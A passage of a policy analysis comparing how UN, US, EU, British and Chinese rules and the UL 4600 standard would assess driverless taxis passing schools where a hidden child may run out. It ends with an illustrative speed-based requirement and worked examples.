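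NHTSA's definition is the best of these for testing a repair, because it does not depend on what caused the violation or who recorded it. The developer should also decide in advance how many failures would trigger a restriction and what evidence would end it. For example, a second failure within a month could keep cars away from active bus routes until the new software has handled 3,000 varied encounters without a failure, in replay and with supervisors on board. If the developer sets these thresholds only after violations begin, it will be under pressure to choose ones that keep the cars running.

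## What laws and technical standards require

In Austin, Waymo decided when the software fix for its cars' behavior around school buses was good enough. No federal agency had to approve the fix before the company installed it. Other legal systems require the developer to convince an outside authority that the software is good enough before installing it.

These systems can be compared using the case of a developer who wants to run a driverless taxi service past a primary school at drop-off, where a child may run out from a queue of waiting cars. The question for each is who would ask for evidence that the taxis can handle this, and when.

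### Two UN texts and a disputed date

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts that share a technical foundation. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. Most of the treaty's members, including the EU and Japan, require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, while a GTR is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

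Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. When the vote took place, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expected GTR 26 to take effect about a month after formal notification, with broader implementation in 2027.

As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not in force. Under a legal notice dated 30 July 2026, the treaty's members have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, on about 30 January 2027. Any member can also opt out of applying it from that date.

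GTR 26 needs no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29's vote formally establishes a GTR, and each country then begins its own process for adopting some or all of it. GTR 26 places no requirements on a country's manufacturers until that country adopts at least part of it.

The guidance document that interprets both texts will be adopted later, in March 2027 at the earliest, according to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Authorities may therefore have to apply a binding regulation with only draft guidance for at least a month.

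### The competent and careful driver

Both texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. But the draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. So it doesn't specify a maximum speed for passing parked cars or a distance at which the car must detect a child.

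GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a passage of the proposed guidance under which manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply the general concept of a competent and careful driver. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or combine methods, and no option is presumed better than the others.

The UN rules would therefore not settle the dispute between Waymo and Koopman about Santa Monica. Waymo could offer its NIEON model, which starts when the child appears, as one of its methods. An authority that agreed with Koopman could reply that a careful driver would already have slowed down, and ask for evidence about how the car drove as it approached the child. The word "careful" gives the authority a good basis for asking, but another authority might not ask, and its approval would also be valid in other member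 countries.

A sensible reason for leaving out numbers is that the safe speed beside a van differs from the safe speed beside a low car, so a single limit would be too high in some places and needlessly low in others. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, accepts the hypothetical driver as a starting point but considers it insufficient without objective criteria that a regulator can check. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) discuss two ways to make such laws more concrete. Lawmakers can specify metrics and checklists, or define terms such as "safety" and "risk" more precisely. For a hidden child, the metric could be a formula that relates speed to the distance in view rather than a fixed speed.

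### The management system, the safety case and the tests

According to UNECE, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control dangers from a vehicle's development to the end of its service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. For the school street, an auditor might ask who can add a scenario to the test catalogue, who can remove one, and how a crossing guard's complaint reaches the engineers.

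The manufacturer must show in a safety case that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, by setting out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. One claim might be that the car slows enough beside a queue of waiting vehicles to stop for a child who runs out at 3 metres per second. The evidence might be measured approach speeds, track tests with a dummy, and simulations of narrower gaps. A safety case is legally useful because it commits the company, before a crash, to reasons that others can check.

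The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. To document those limits honestly, a manufacturer that had checked its simulator only with adult dummies would have to say so.

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposed guidance under which assessors may choose scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in the safety case. They may run the tests virtually and include conditions at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). An assessor could therefore ask for a dart-out test even if the manufacturer had left it out.

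### Clauses that apply to a hidden child

The table lists the main provisions relevant to the school case. The first five come from the UN texts and the last two from proposals for the guidance.

| Subject | What it asks for | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Causing collisions | The ADS's driving must not cause a collision | Driving too fast past the queue might count as a cause |
| Detection | The ADS must detect and respond to relevant objects and events | Covers the child once visible, and arguably the queue itself |
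| Severity | The ADS must aim to reduce the harm if it cannot avoid a collision | Brake hard even when it is too late to stop |
| Traffic | The ADS must obey traffic law and not unreasonably disrupt traffic | Keep to the school-zone limit, but do not block the street |
| Foreseeable conditions | The authority audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover them | Include children running out at drop-off |
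| Coverage | Assess the surroundings, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules together | A long list of scenarios is not enough by itself |
| Realistic road users | Tests should reflect the range of people and behaviour in the ODD | Use children of several heights who run as well as walk |

None of these provisions sets an approach speed. The ban on causing a collision comes closest to requiring a car to slow down beforehand, but how strongly it does so depends on whether the car's approach speed can count as a cause.

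SAE has proposed guidance on this point. If the ADS is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the ADS played a part, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The phrase "played a part" is helpful because it includes collisions for which the ADS was not mainly to blame. An assessor should still ask the manufacturer to include the approach in its analysis.

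Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In its paper, Japan says the behaviour of these systems is hard to reproduce and the causes of an accident are hard to trace.

The clause on disrupting traffic could discourage caution if a manufacturer read it as a duty to keep up with other cars. A British proposal for the guidance makes this reading less likely. Under it, normal interactions, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting at a turn, do not break the rule even when other drivers have to adjust their speed. Slowing beside a school queue seems to fit that description, though the guidance would be better if it named this as an example.

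The requirement for realistic road users could have the largest practical effect. A manufacturer that tested only with the slow-moving child dummies described earlier would have trouble showing that those dummies represent the children on a school street. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify their number of participants statistically.

The rules still have gaps. Britain has compiled a list of mismatches in Regulation 185, where a requirement has no matching assessment provision or an assessment provision has no matching requirement. The drafting group also says that the subjects the original texts do not address include remote assistance. A remote agent's wrong answer, like the one that sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus in January, could therefore fall outside the detailed rules, although an auditor could still raise it under safety management. The group's plan for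 its next phase of work runs to 2028.

### What manufacturers must report

Once an automated driving system is in use, its manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain among the reportable events. These requirements go further than the US crash-reporting order, which omits near misses. If a car braked hard and stopped just short of a child, the authority might learn of it even though no one was hurt.

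Even this would miss a car that regularly drives too fast past parked vehicles, as long as nobody steps out. The European Commission has presented research to the drafting group on measures that might give earlier warning, tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the road user ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time to a potential collision scored 0.832.

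Both measures work only when the car has detected another road user. A child who stays behind a van produces no warning, however fast the car passes. To address this danger, the manufacturer should report how fast the car approaches places where someone could be hidden.

### The United States: action after deployment

US manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can investigate afterwards and require a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Its inquiries into the Santa Monica crash and the school-bus violations are investigations of this kind.

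No federal standard covers how an ADS should drive. The obstructed-child test in FMVSS 127 measures emergency braking from a fixed speed. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles, particularly those with an ADS. The review should help a manufacturer certify a car without a steering wheel, but it does not address how that car should approach a school.

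Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and "competent and careful" would be hard to define that way.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on possible chapters on topics including safety cases, driving skills, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The list has a chapter on work zones but none on school zones. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems and is intended to replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework.

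State law can require approval before a company tests or deploys autonomous vehicles. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test without a driver and another to deploy its cars. It must describe its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive themselves, and provide information about its testing. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately licenses passenger services. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

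These powers could keep a service away from schools until the company produced better evidence, but only if an official decided to use them. Consumer Reports wants any federal framework to preserve state and local authority, and mentions school zones among the places where state and local officials oversee driverless cars. In its December 2024 survey, 52% of US adults thought their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how driverless cars operate locally, and 21% thought it should not. The argument against local control is that differing local rules make a service harder to run and its software harder to test. But a city's knowledge of where children cross is useful even if the state makes the final decision.

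### The European Union: approval first, with a cap

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), still in force with amendments, sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A national approval authority or its technical service must assess the automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle, and the manufacturer must report data on how the system performs in use. National governments still control where such vehicles may operate, so a country could restrict them near schools.

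The EU regulation addresses hidden pedestrians more directly than the UN provisions listed above. It requires vehicles to act in anticipation when a critical situation could develop, for example when a pedestrian or cyclist is hidden from view. But its numerical requirement for avoiding a pedestrian covers only someone in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft because its tests focused mainly on other vehicles and did not explicitly assess anticipation. A manufacturer might therefore pass the only numerical pedestrian test while providing very little evidence of how its vehicle responds when a pedestrian darts out.

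The regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another. At an average of 20 mph, this is one death per 200 million miles. In the earlier illustration, human drivers killed one child pedestrian per 16 billion miles. A fleet could kill child pedestrians at 80 times that rate and still meet the EU target, if it killed no one else. Authorities should therefore ask for a separate target for children.

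Until recently, the EU limited every kind of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to register unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. The limit still applies to driverless taxis.

The new parking rules are in some ways the clearest legal text on hidden pedestrians. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must adapt its speed "in an anticipatory manner". It must avoid all collisions with road users who cross its path in the direction of travel, and the tests include obstructed moving objects. The manufacturer must also state the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and respond to. Because this minimum is based on the system's abilities rather than on who might be in the car park, an authority should ask whether it includes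 toddlers.

Requiring a car to avoid every collision is much easier at parking speeds than on a street, and would be unrealistic for a taxi at 25 mph. But the duty to state the smallest person the car can detect would work just as well on a street outside a school.

### Great Britain: two tests of safety

Britain has chosen a single national system instead of dividing the work between national and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Exploring regulatory pathways toward the safe adoption of autonomous vehicles*. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it that way. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Services without a human in charge also need a licensed operator.

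The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer overall. A fleet could meet one aim without the other. The imaginary fleet described earlier, with a good overall record but a poor one on dart-outs, would make roads safer overall, but outside a school it would be less safe than a careful driver.

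Neither aim singles out children, so how strictly an assessor could examine the school case depends on the details of the principles and on whether they apply to each kind of situation or only to driving as a whole.

The Act also lets regulators suspend an authorisation after deployment, and lets specialist inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. Such a law would be relevant to a dispute like the one over Cruise's disclosures in 2023.

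In 2025 the British government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier passenger pilots. Britain belongs to the 1958 treaty, so Regulation 185 could provide the technical approval that comes before authorisation.

### China: a mandatory standard from 2027

China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it, so the standard will apply mainly before deployment. Driverless taxi services also need permission from the cities where they run.

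According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group that China's rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. If those provisions include pass marks for pedestrian tests, Chinese authorities will have less to negotiate with each manufacturer than authorities applying Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the Chinese standard describes how a car must stop safely when it can no longer drive, but does not mention children or schools.

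New vehicle types do not have to meet the standard until July 2027, and existing types have another year. A fleet already on the road could therefore drive past schools in the meantime without having to show that it complies.

### UL 4600: a voluntary standard for safety cases

A law can require a safety case without explaining how to write a good one. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, offers guidance on this. Koopman, whose criticism of Waymo appears earlier, led its development. The standard requires an independently assessed safety case for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, but it sets no minimum level of driving performance.

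Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are lists of hazards, design problems and mistakes in reasoning that the developer must consider. If a topic does not apply, the developer has to explain why, which makes omissions easier to find. For the school street, an assessor could ask where the safety case deals with occlusion and children, and the developer would need to point to an argument or explain why there isn't one.

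The standard also uses safety performance indicators, which test whether a claim in the safety case remains true. If a developer claims that its cars pass school queues at no more than 13 mph, the indicator could be the share of passes above that speed. When the share exceeds its limit, the developer has to correct the cars or revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. Unlike measures that depend on a visible road user, this indicator would also cover passes when nobody is in view.

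BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers related topics for Levels 3 and 4, from design and testing to activities after deployment. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published, which limits its immediate use for existing fleets.

Following UL 4600 does not by itself make a car safe. A developer can answer every prompt with weak evidence, and an assessor whom the developer pays may be reluctant to object. Consumer Reports likewise warns that safety cases in general could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. The standard is most useful when a regulator, insurer or customer requires it and reads the assessment.

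### A hidden child under each system

The table shows how each regime applies to the taxi service outside the school, assuming that Regulation 185, the British scheme and the Chinese standard have taken effect.

| Regime | Evidence before the service starts | After a car hits a child |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 185 | Safety case, audited scenarios and test results; the authority may add a dart-out test | Prompt report to the authority, with a follow-up where required |
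| US federal law | Self-certification to vehicle standards, with no required evidence about dart-outs | Crash report within five days, then a possible defect investigation and recall |
| California | Permit application covering the ODD and testing | The state may restrict or suspend the permit |
| EU regulation | Safety assessment that covers anticipation of obstructed pedestrians | Report to the approval authority |
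| Great Britain | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety principles | Investigation by inspectors, and possible suspension |
| China | Proof of compliance with GB 44721:2026, plus city permission | Possible restriction or recall |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Independently assessed safety case that addresses the hazard | Developer reviews the claims that failed |

The case for the US approach is that it let companies put cars on the road early, and Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. A long approval process might have delayed that benefit. Regulators who had never seen a driverless car drive past a school might also have asked the wrong questions, while real driving reveals problems that nobody thought to test.

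A child darting into the road outside a school is foreseeable, and a developer can test for it before the car carries passengers. If regulators step in only after something goes wrong, the first outside review may come only after a car has hit a child. Prior approval is most useful for dangers like this one, which are easy to foresee but too rare to show up quickly in crash records. The assessor does need to examine how the car approaches the school as well as how it brakes.

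Software updates make prior approval harder. A UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. Such a review might have caught the school-bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release, but it might have delayed the November repair.

Authorities could reduce this problem by treating the two kinds of update differently. A developer that wants its cars to slow down more, or to avoid school streets altogether, could make the change immediately and report it, provided its own tests found no new danger. An update that lets cars drive faster past parked vehicles, or start serving schools at drop-off, would need approval first. The August release would have been hard to classify because its effect on school buses was unintended. To catch such effects, authorities could require every release to pass a fixed set of school-bus and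 dart-out tests.

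## Writing a robustness requirement that can be checked

A fixed set of dart-out tests needs a written requirement, worded so that a developer and a regulator who examine the same car will agree on whether it passes. The laws described so far leave most of that wording open. Whoever drafts it has to specify what the developer must do or show, and how good the result must be.

### Four forms of requirement

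A rule of conduct governs how the car drives whether or not anyone steps into the road. It might limit the car's speed according to the gap it leaves when passing a parked van. Testers can then measure compliance every time the car passes one, and the rule still applies when a child runs out for a reason nobody listed.

A performance test puts the car through scenario variants that the developer has not seen and counts the failures. The result depends on what the test counts as a failure. Graubohm and colleagues describe the EU regulation as requiring a car to lose at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who was hidden before crossing. They think this is physically impossible in some scenarios, because the pedestrian may appear at any distance. Read literally, the clause would also pass a car that approached at 50 km/h and hit a child at 30, but fail one that approached at 25 and hit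 the child at 10. A limit on impact speed would avoid this second problem.

A duty of process requires the developer to keep a scenario list, submit a safety case to audit and monitor the fleet. The UN rules of June 2026 rely heavily on such duties. This is the only form of requirement that makes anyone look for scenarios missing from the list. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a release. One is based on how quickly engineers are discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate suggests that the list is becoming more complete, though the rate would also fall if the engineers searched less hard.

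Limiting where and when the car drives keeps it away from the danger, as the school-hour limits requested in Austin and Atlanta would have done.

| Form | How to measure it | How to game it | Can needless slowness pass? | Unlisted scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of conduct | Speed logs from every pass | Overstate the room beside the van | Yes | Covers any that start from the same hiding place |
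| Test on unseen variants | Failures per run | Tune the car to the style of the test | Yes, without paired runs in which nobody appears | Covers new variants but not new kinds |
| Duty of process | Audit, which depends on judgement | Write weak arguments at great length | Yes, unless the auditor checks for delay | Developer must search for them |
| Limit on place and time | Location logs | Drop children just outside the boundary | Does not arise, but passengers lose the service | Covers all of them inside the boundary and none outside |

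A good requirement would combine these forms, because their weaknesses differ. A conduct rule can govern the vehicle's approach, and a sealed test can check its response. The process duty covers what both miss, and the limit on where and when the vehicle may operate is the fallback if the evidence worsens.

### How good is good enough?

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global acceptance criteria, which apply to the vehicle's operation as a whole, from criteria for particular scenarios. The most familiar global criterion is that the fleet should cause less harm than human drivers would, which engineers call a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate a fleet's total risk R from its scenarios:

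R = Σ (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

The sum runs over every scenario in the ODD, so a large improvement in one can offset a deterioration in another.

A stricter criterion is that the fleet should be no worse than human drivers in any important scenario or for any group. The British government's consultation on its draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), comes close to this when it says vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". An assessor would still have to decide what counts as disproportionate.

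A regulator could instead set a fixed ceiling, such as the EU's suggested target of one death per ten million hours. The regulator would not have to estimate how well people drive, but checking that a vehicle meets the ceiling would take a great deal of driving, which is partly why the British government declined to set a numerical target. Small trials would not produce enough data for years, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

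The remaining criterion is that the fleet should have no crash that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. Applied to every crash, this nearly requires perfection, because a large fleet will eventually have such a crash. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that rules written with an absolute idea of safety can leave developers legally exposed or keep the technology off the road altogether. They add that very cautious driving sacrifices mobility, which is the main purpose of a car.

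There is no settled public view on which to base the requirement. When the Law Commissions, Britain's law-reform bodies, consulted on three possible standards, all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

### Passing overall and failing children

The numbers in this table are invented. They compare serious injuries over the same distance on the same streets.

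| Who is hurt | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 300 | 60 |
| Adult pedestrians and cyclists | 80 | 30 |
| Children near schools | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 385 | 105 |

The fleet causes 73% fewer serious injuries than human drivers but injures three times as many children near schools. It therefore easily passes a test of total harm and fails any test that counts injuries to those children separately.

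Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a more extreme hypothetical, in which total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. They argue that this would be a problem even though net harm had fallen, because the technology would have moved risk onto people who are easily hurt. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that how much risk a road user bears should depend on how vulnerable the person is, whether the exposure is voluntary and whether the person has consented. A child outside a school has a strong claim to protection on all three grounds, because the child is easily hurt and, unlike a passenger who chose the ride, has to be there and has not agreed to the risk.

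Banning the hypothetical fleet would spare ten children but lead to 290 more injuries among other people. A regulator could instead ban it only from school streets at drop-off and pick-up, when human drivers would take over. If those streets at those times account for 1% of the other injuries, the children's injuries would fall from 15 to five, the other groups' would rise by about three, and the total would fall from 105 to about 98.

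Applying the group criterion to many groups makes a false alarm likely. If a regulator checks 20 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers for every group will fail at least one check 64% of the time. The regulator should therefore name a few groups in advance. For those too small to judge from crash records, such as children near schools, it should rely on scenario tests.

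### Lives saved, and the cost of delay

Those who would judge a fleet by its total have a strong argument, because people die while regulators wait for something better. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by the researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. If cars 10% safer than the average driver had gone on sale in 2020 and then improved, they would have saved an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars would have saved 580,000. Across 500 versions of the future, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run. (Kalra's husband co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, which RAND disclosed.)

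Doctors have also argued for driverless cars. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who compares the case for them to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he says of the 100 or more Americans who die on the roads each day, "If this was a disease, we would have declared war." Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that he and Eric Topol organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, urging governments to remove barriers to the cars.

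One reply is that the evidence on deaths is still thin. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says the cars will have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how they compare on fatalities. The evidence on injuries is much better, so this reply only weakens the argument.

Estimates of how many crashes driverless cars prevent also depend on which miles they replace. Hatlestad (2026) notes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo's cars drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. An empty mile prevents a human driver's crash only if a human taxi would also have driven it empty. Human taxis would have driven some of those miles, so the number of crashes prevented is probably between half of the usual estimate and all of it.

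The most important reply is that the harm from delay depends on how much driving the requirement delays. The RAND comparison involves holding back every autonomous car for 20 years. On Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about one crash with a serious injury or death per five million miles, so keeping its whole fleet off the road for a month would lead to three or four such crashes. If school streets at drop-off and pick-up make up 1% of its miles, keeping the cars off only those streets at those times would lead to about one every two and a half years. Changing Lanes also objects that the argument from delay would justify any system that was safer overall than the average driver, however it behaved around children.

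Kalra thought the right safety threshold lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. A backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a modest delay in deployment would.

### A duty of care in each crash

Koopman and Widen argue that low total risk cannot excuse careless driving. They imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it classifies the junction as clear, and a study showing that this reduces rear-end collisions. They argue that people would still regard the car as unreasonably risky, because its maker had programmed it to break the law and it might roll into a pedestrian it had failed to detect. On this view, safety is a set of constraints, and low total risk is only one of them. Koopman also thinks that statistical claims will not win public acceptance unless the cars look better than a human driver when crashes are judged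 one at a time.

In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne call for tougher wording in Britain's draft principles, which would have vehicles "be considerate around" children and other vulnerable people. They consider this weaker than the careful-driver standard it is meant to express. They want vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, though they grant that this may be too ambitious at first.

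The usual objection to judging a crash by what a careful driver might have done is that it relies on hindsight. Changing Lanes answers that pilots and doctors also use discretion, and that professional agreement about good practice has kept reviews of their mistakes from becoming arbitrary. There is no such agreement yet about how fast to pass a queue of cars outside a school. Until there is, the fact that a careful driver might have avoided a crash is a good reason to investigate it, but a poor basis for deciding whether the vehicle meets the requirement.

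Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, say there is no need to choose between measuring total harm and measuring conduct in single events, because the company does both. Doing both is sensible, but their paper contains no numerical targets and gives none of the twelve criteria priority over the rest. If a release reduced total harm but behaved worse around children, an outsider could not tell from the paper what Waymo would do.

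### Flexible process or fixed tests

The argument for flexibility is that written requirements cannot cover every street situation. Developers also aim to pass a fixed test once they know it, and an assessor who judges behaviour in context can object to problems that no test covers. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the British technology trade body techUK supports principles based on behaviour instead of numerical targets, and asks regulators to apply them flexibly.

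NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". This certainty helps small developers most, because they cannot afford to negotiate the meaning of "careful" with each authority.

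The two sides disagree less than they appear to. techUK also asks for further guidance, which it calls vital for clarity, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready. A regulator could fix the method and the pass mark but change the test cases each time, so that developers would know what they had to achieve but could not prepare for the specific cases.

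### Trust and consent

Some critics focus on who gets to decide. Hatlestad, a climate campaigner in San Diego, wants local control over the cars and public data on where they stall. In its filings, Waymo has redacted where its cars stop away from the kerb and how long stoppages last. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, once championed the company but now demands, "Prove it before you deploy it." The strongest version of this position is that people on foot bear a risk they did not choose, so they should at least be able to see the evidence and have a say in how much is enough.

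One reply is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and human drivers injure more of them. Opponents of driverless cars may also have other motives. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos save lives. So why are some people still skeptical?* (2026) cites a count in which labour unions made up 78% of the organisations opposing driverless cars, though the analyst who made it concedes that his measures are imperfect. But a union's motives don't affect whether its members should be able to read the test results.

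Consent also affects how to word the requirement. The British government commissioned six public workshops on the "careful and competent" standard. Participants found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but liked it more when they learned that it required better driving than the average driver's. They described good driving more in terms of behaviour than statistics. Parents can judge "passes the parked cars at 11 mph" far more easily than a ratio of injury rates.

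### A sample requirement

The requirement below is an illustration. No regulator has proposed it, and its values are round numbers that anyone drafting a real requirement would have to justify.

The hardest value to choose is how much harm to accept. Suppose a child runs out when the car, if it did not brake, would reach the crossing point at the same moment as the child. With T the child's time to reach the car's path, t the car's response time, v its speed and a its deceleration, the earlier formula for the impact speed u becomes

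u = √(v² − 2av(T − t))

Setting u to zero gives the no-contact speeds calculated earlier. Setting it to a chosen limit U gives a higher permitted speed:

v = a(T − t) + √(a²(T − t)² + U²)

If the child would reach the car's path before the brakes come on, the permitted speed is U. As before, the table assumes that the child runs at 3 m/s, that the car brakes at 7 m/s² after a response time of 0.3 seconds, and that a car close enough to get past before the child reaches its path does so.

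| Room to the side | No contact | Impact at no more than 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 mph | 11 mph |
| 1.5 m | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 2 m | 11 mph | 17 mph |
| 3 m | 22 mph | 25 mph (the posted limit) |

Allowing a slow impact makes an unworkable rule practical, but the rule must then state that the car may hit a child at 10 mph, which can still cause injury. The illustration uses the right-hand column.

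| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Streets within 300 metres of a school entrance, from 45 minutes before the school day starts until 15 minutes after, and the same around its end, wherever something beside the car's path could hide a child one metre tall |
| Values | The child runs at 3 metres per second from the nearest hiding place; the developer measures response time and braking on the actual car, in dry and wet conditions |
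| Conduct | The car approaches slowly enough that it would hit this child at no more than 10 mph |
| Pass mark | At least 99.9% of passes on the road comply; no simulated impact exceeds 10 mph in 300 unseen variants in daylight and 300 after dark; 30 track runs confirm the simulator's predictions to within 1 mph |
| Check against over-caution | The assessor repeats every variant with nobody hidden, and the car passes at 80% or more of the permitted speed without stopping |
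| Evidence | Logs of speed and room at every pass; variants that an outside assessor writes and uses once; a safety case that justifies the values; public results every quarter |
| Withdrawal | Cars leave these streets at these hours if one hits a child at more than 10 mph or while exceeding the permitted speed, or if over 0.1% of passes in a week exceed it; they return after the developer finds the cause and the car passes a new set of variants |

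By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure in each group support a failure rate below 1%. The over-caution check serves the same purpose as Waymo's "impeded progress" criterion, under which the company compares improper stops and slowing with target rates. The withdrawal clause covers only school streets at school hours, so the developer can comply immediately without closing the rest of its service.

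The conduct clause matters most because the Santa Monica car would have passed a test based only on impacts. Its reported impact speed, under 6 mph, was within the impact limit. If the car had one metre of room beside the queue, the conduct clause would have limited it to about 11 mph instead of 17.

### A hard case for the drafter

A burst pipe closes the school at 11:30 on a Wednesday morning. Parents' cars line the street, and a driverless car passes them at 25 mph with 1.5 metres of room. This complies with the rule, which does not apply at that hour. If a child runs out at the worst moment, the car hits them at about 22 mph.

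Applying the rule throughout the school day is more reliable than asking schools to notify operators of early closures, because the school office is likely to forget on such a day. With the same room to the side, the rule adds about 15 seconds of travel time for every 200 metres of parked cars.

That fixes the problem with the hours, but suppose the child is on a scooter moving at 5 metres per second, and the car is doing the permitted 14 mph. The child reaches the car's path in 0.3 seconds, just as the brakes come on, and the car hits the child at 14 mph. The developer has followed the conduct rule exactly, but its cars must still come off the street under the withdrawal clause.

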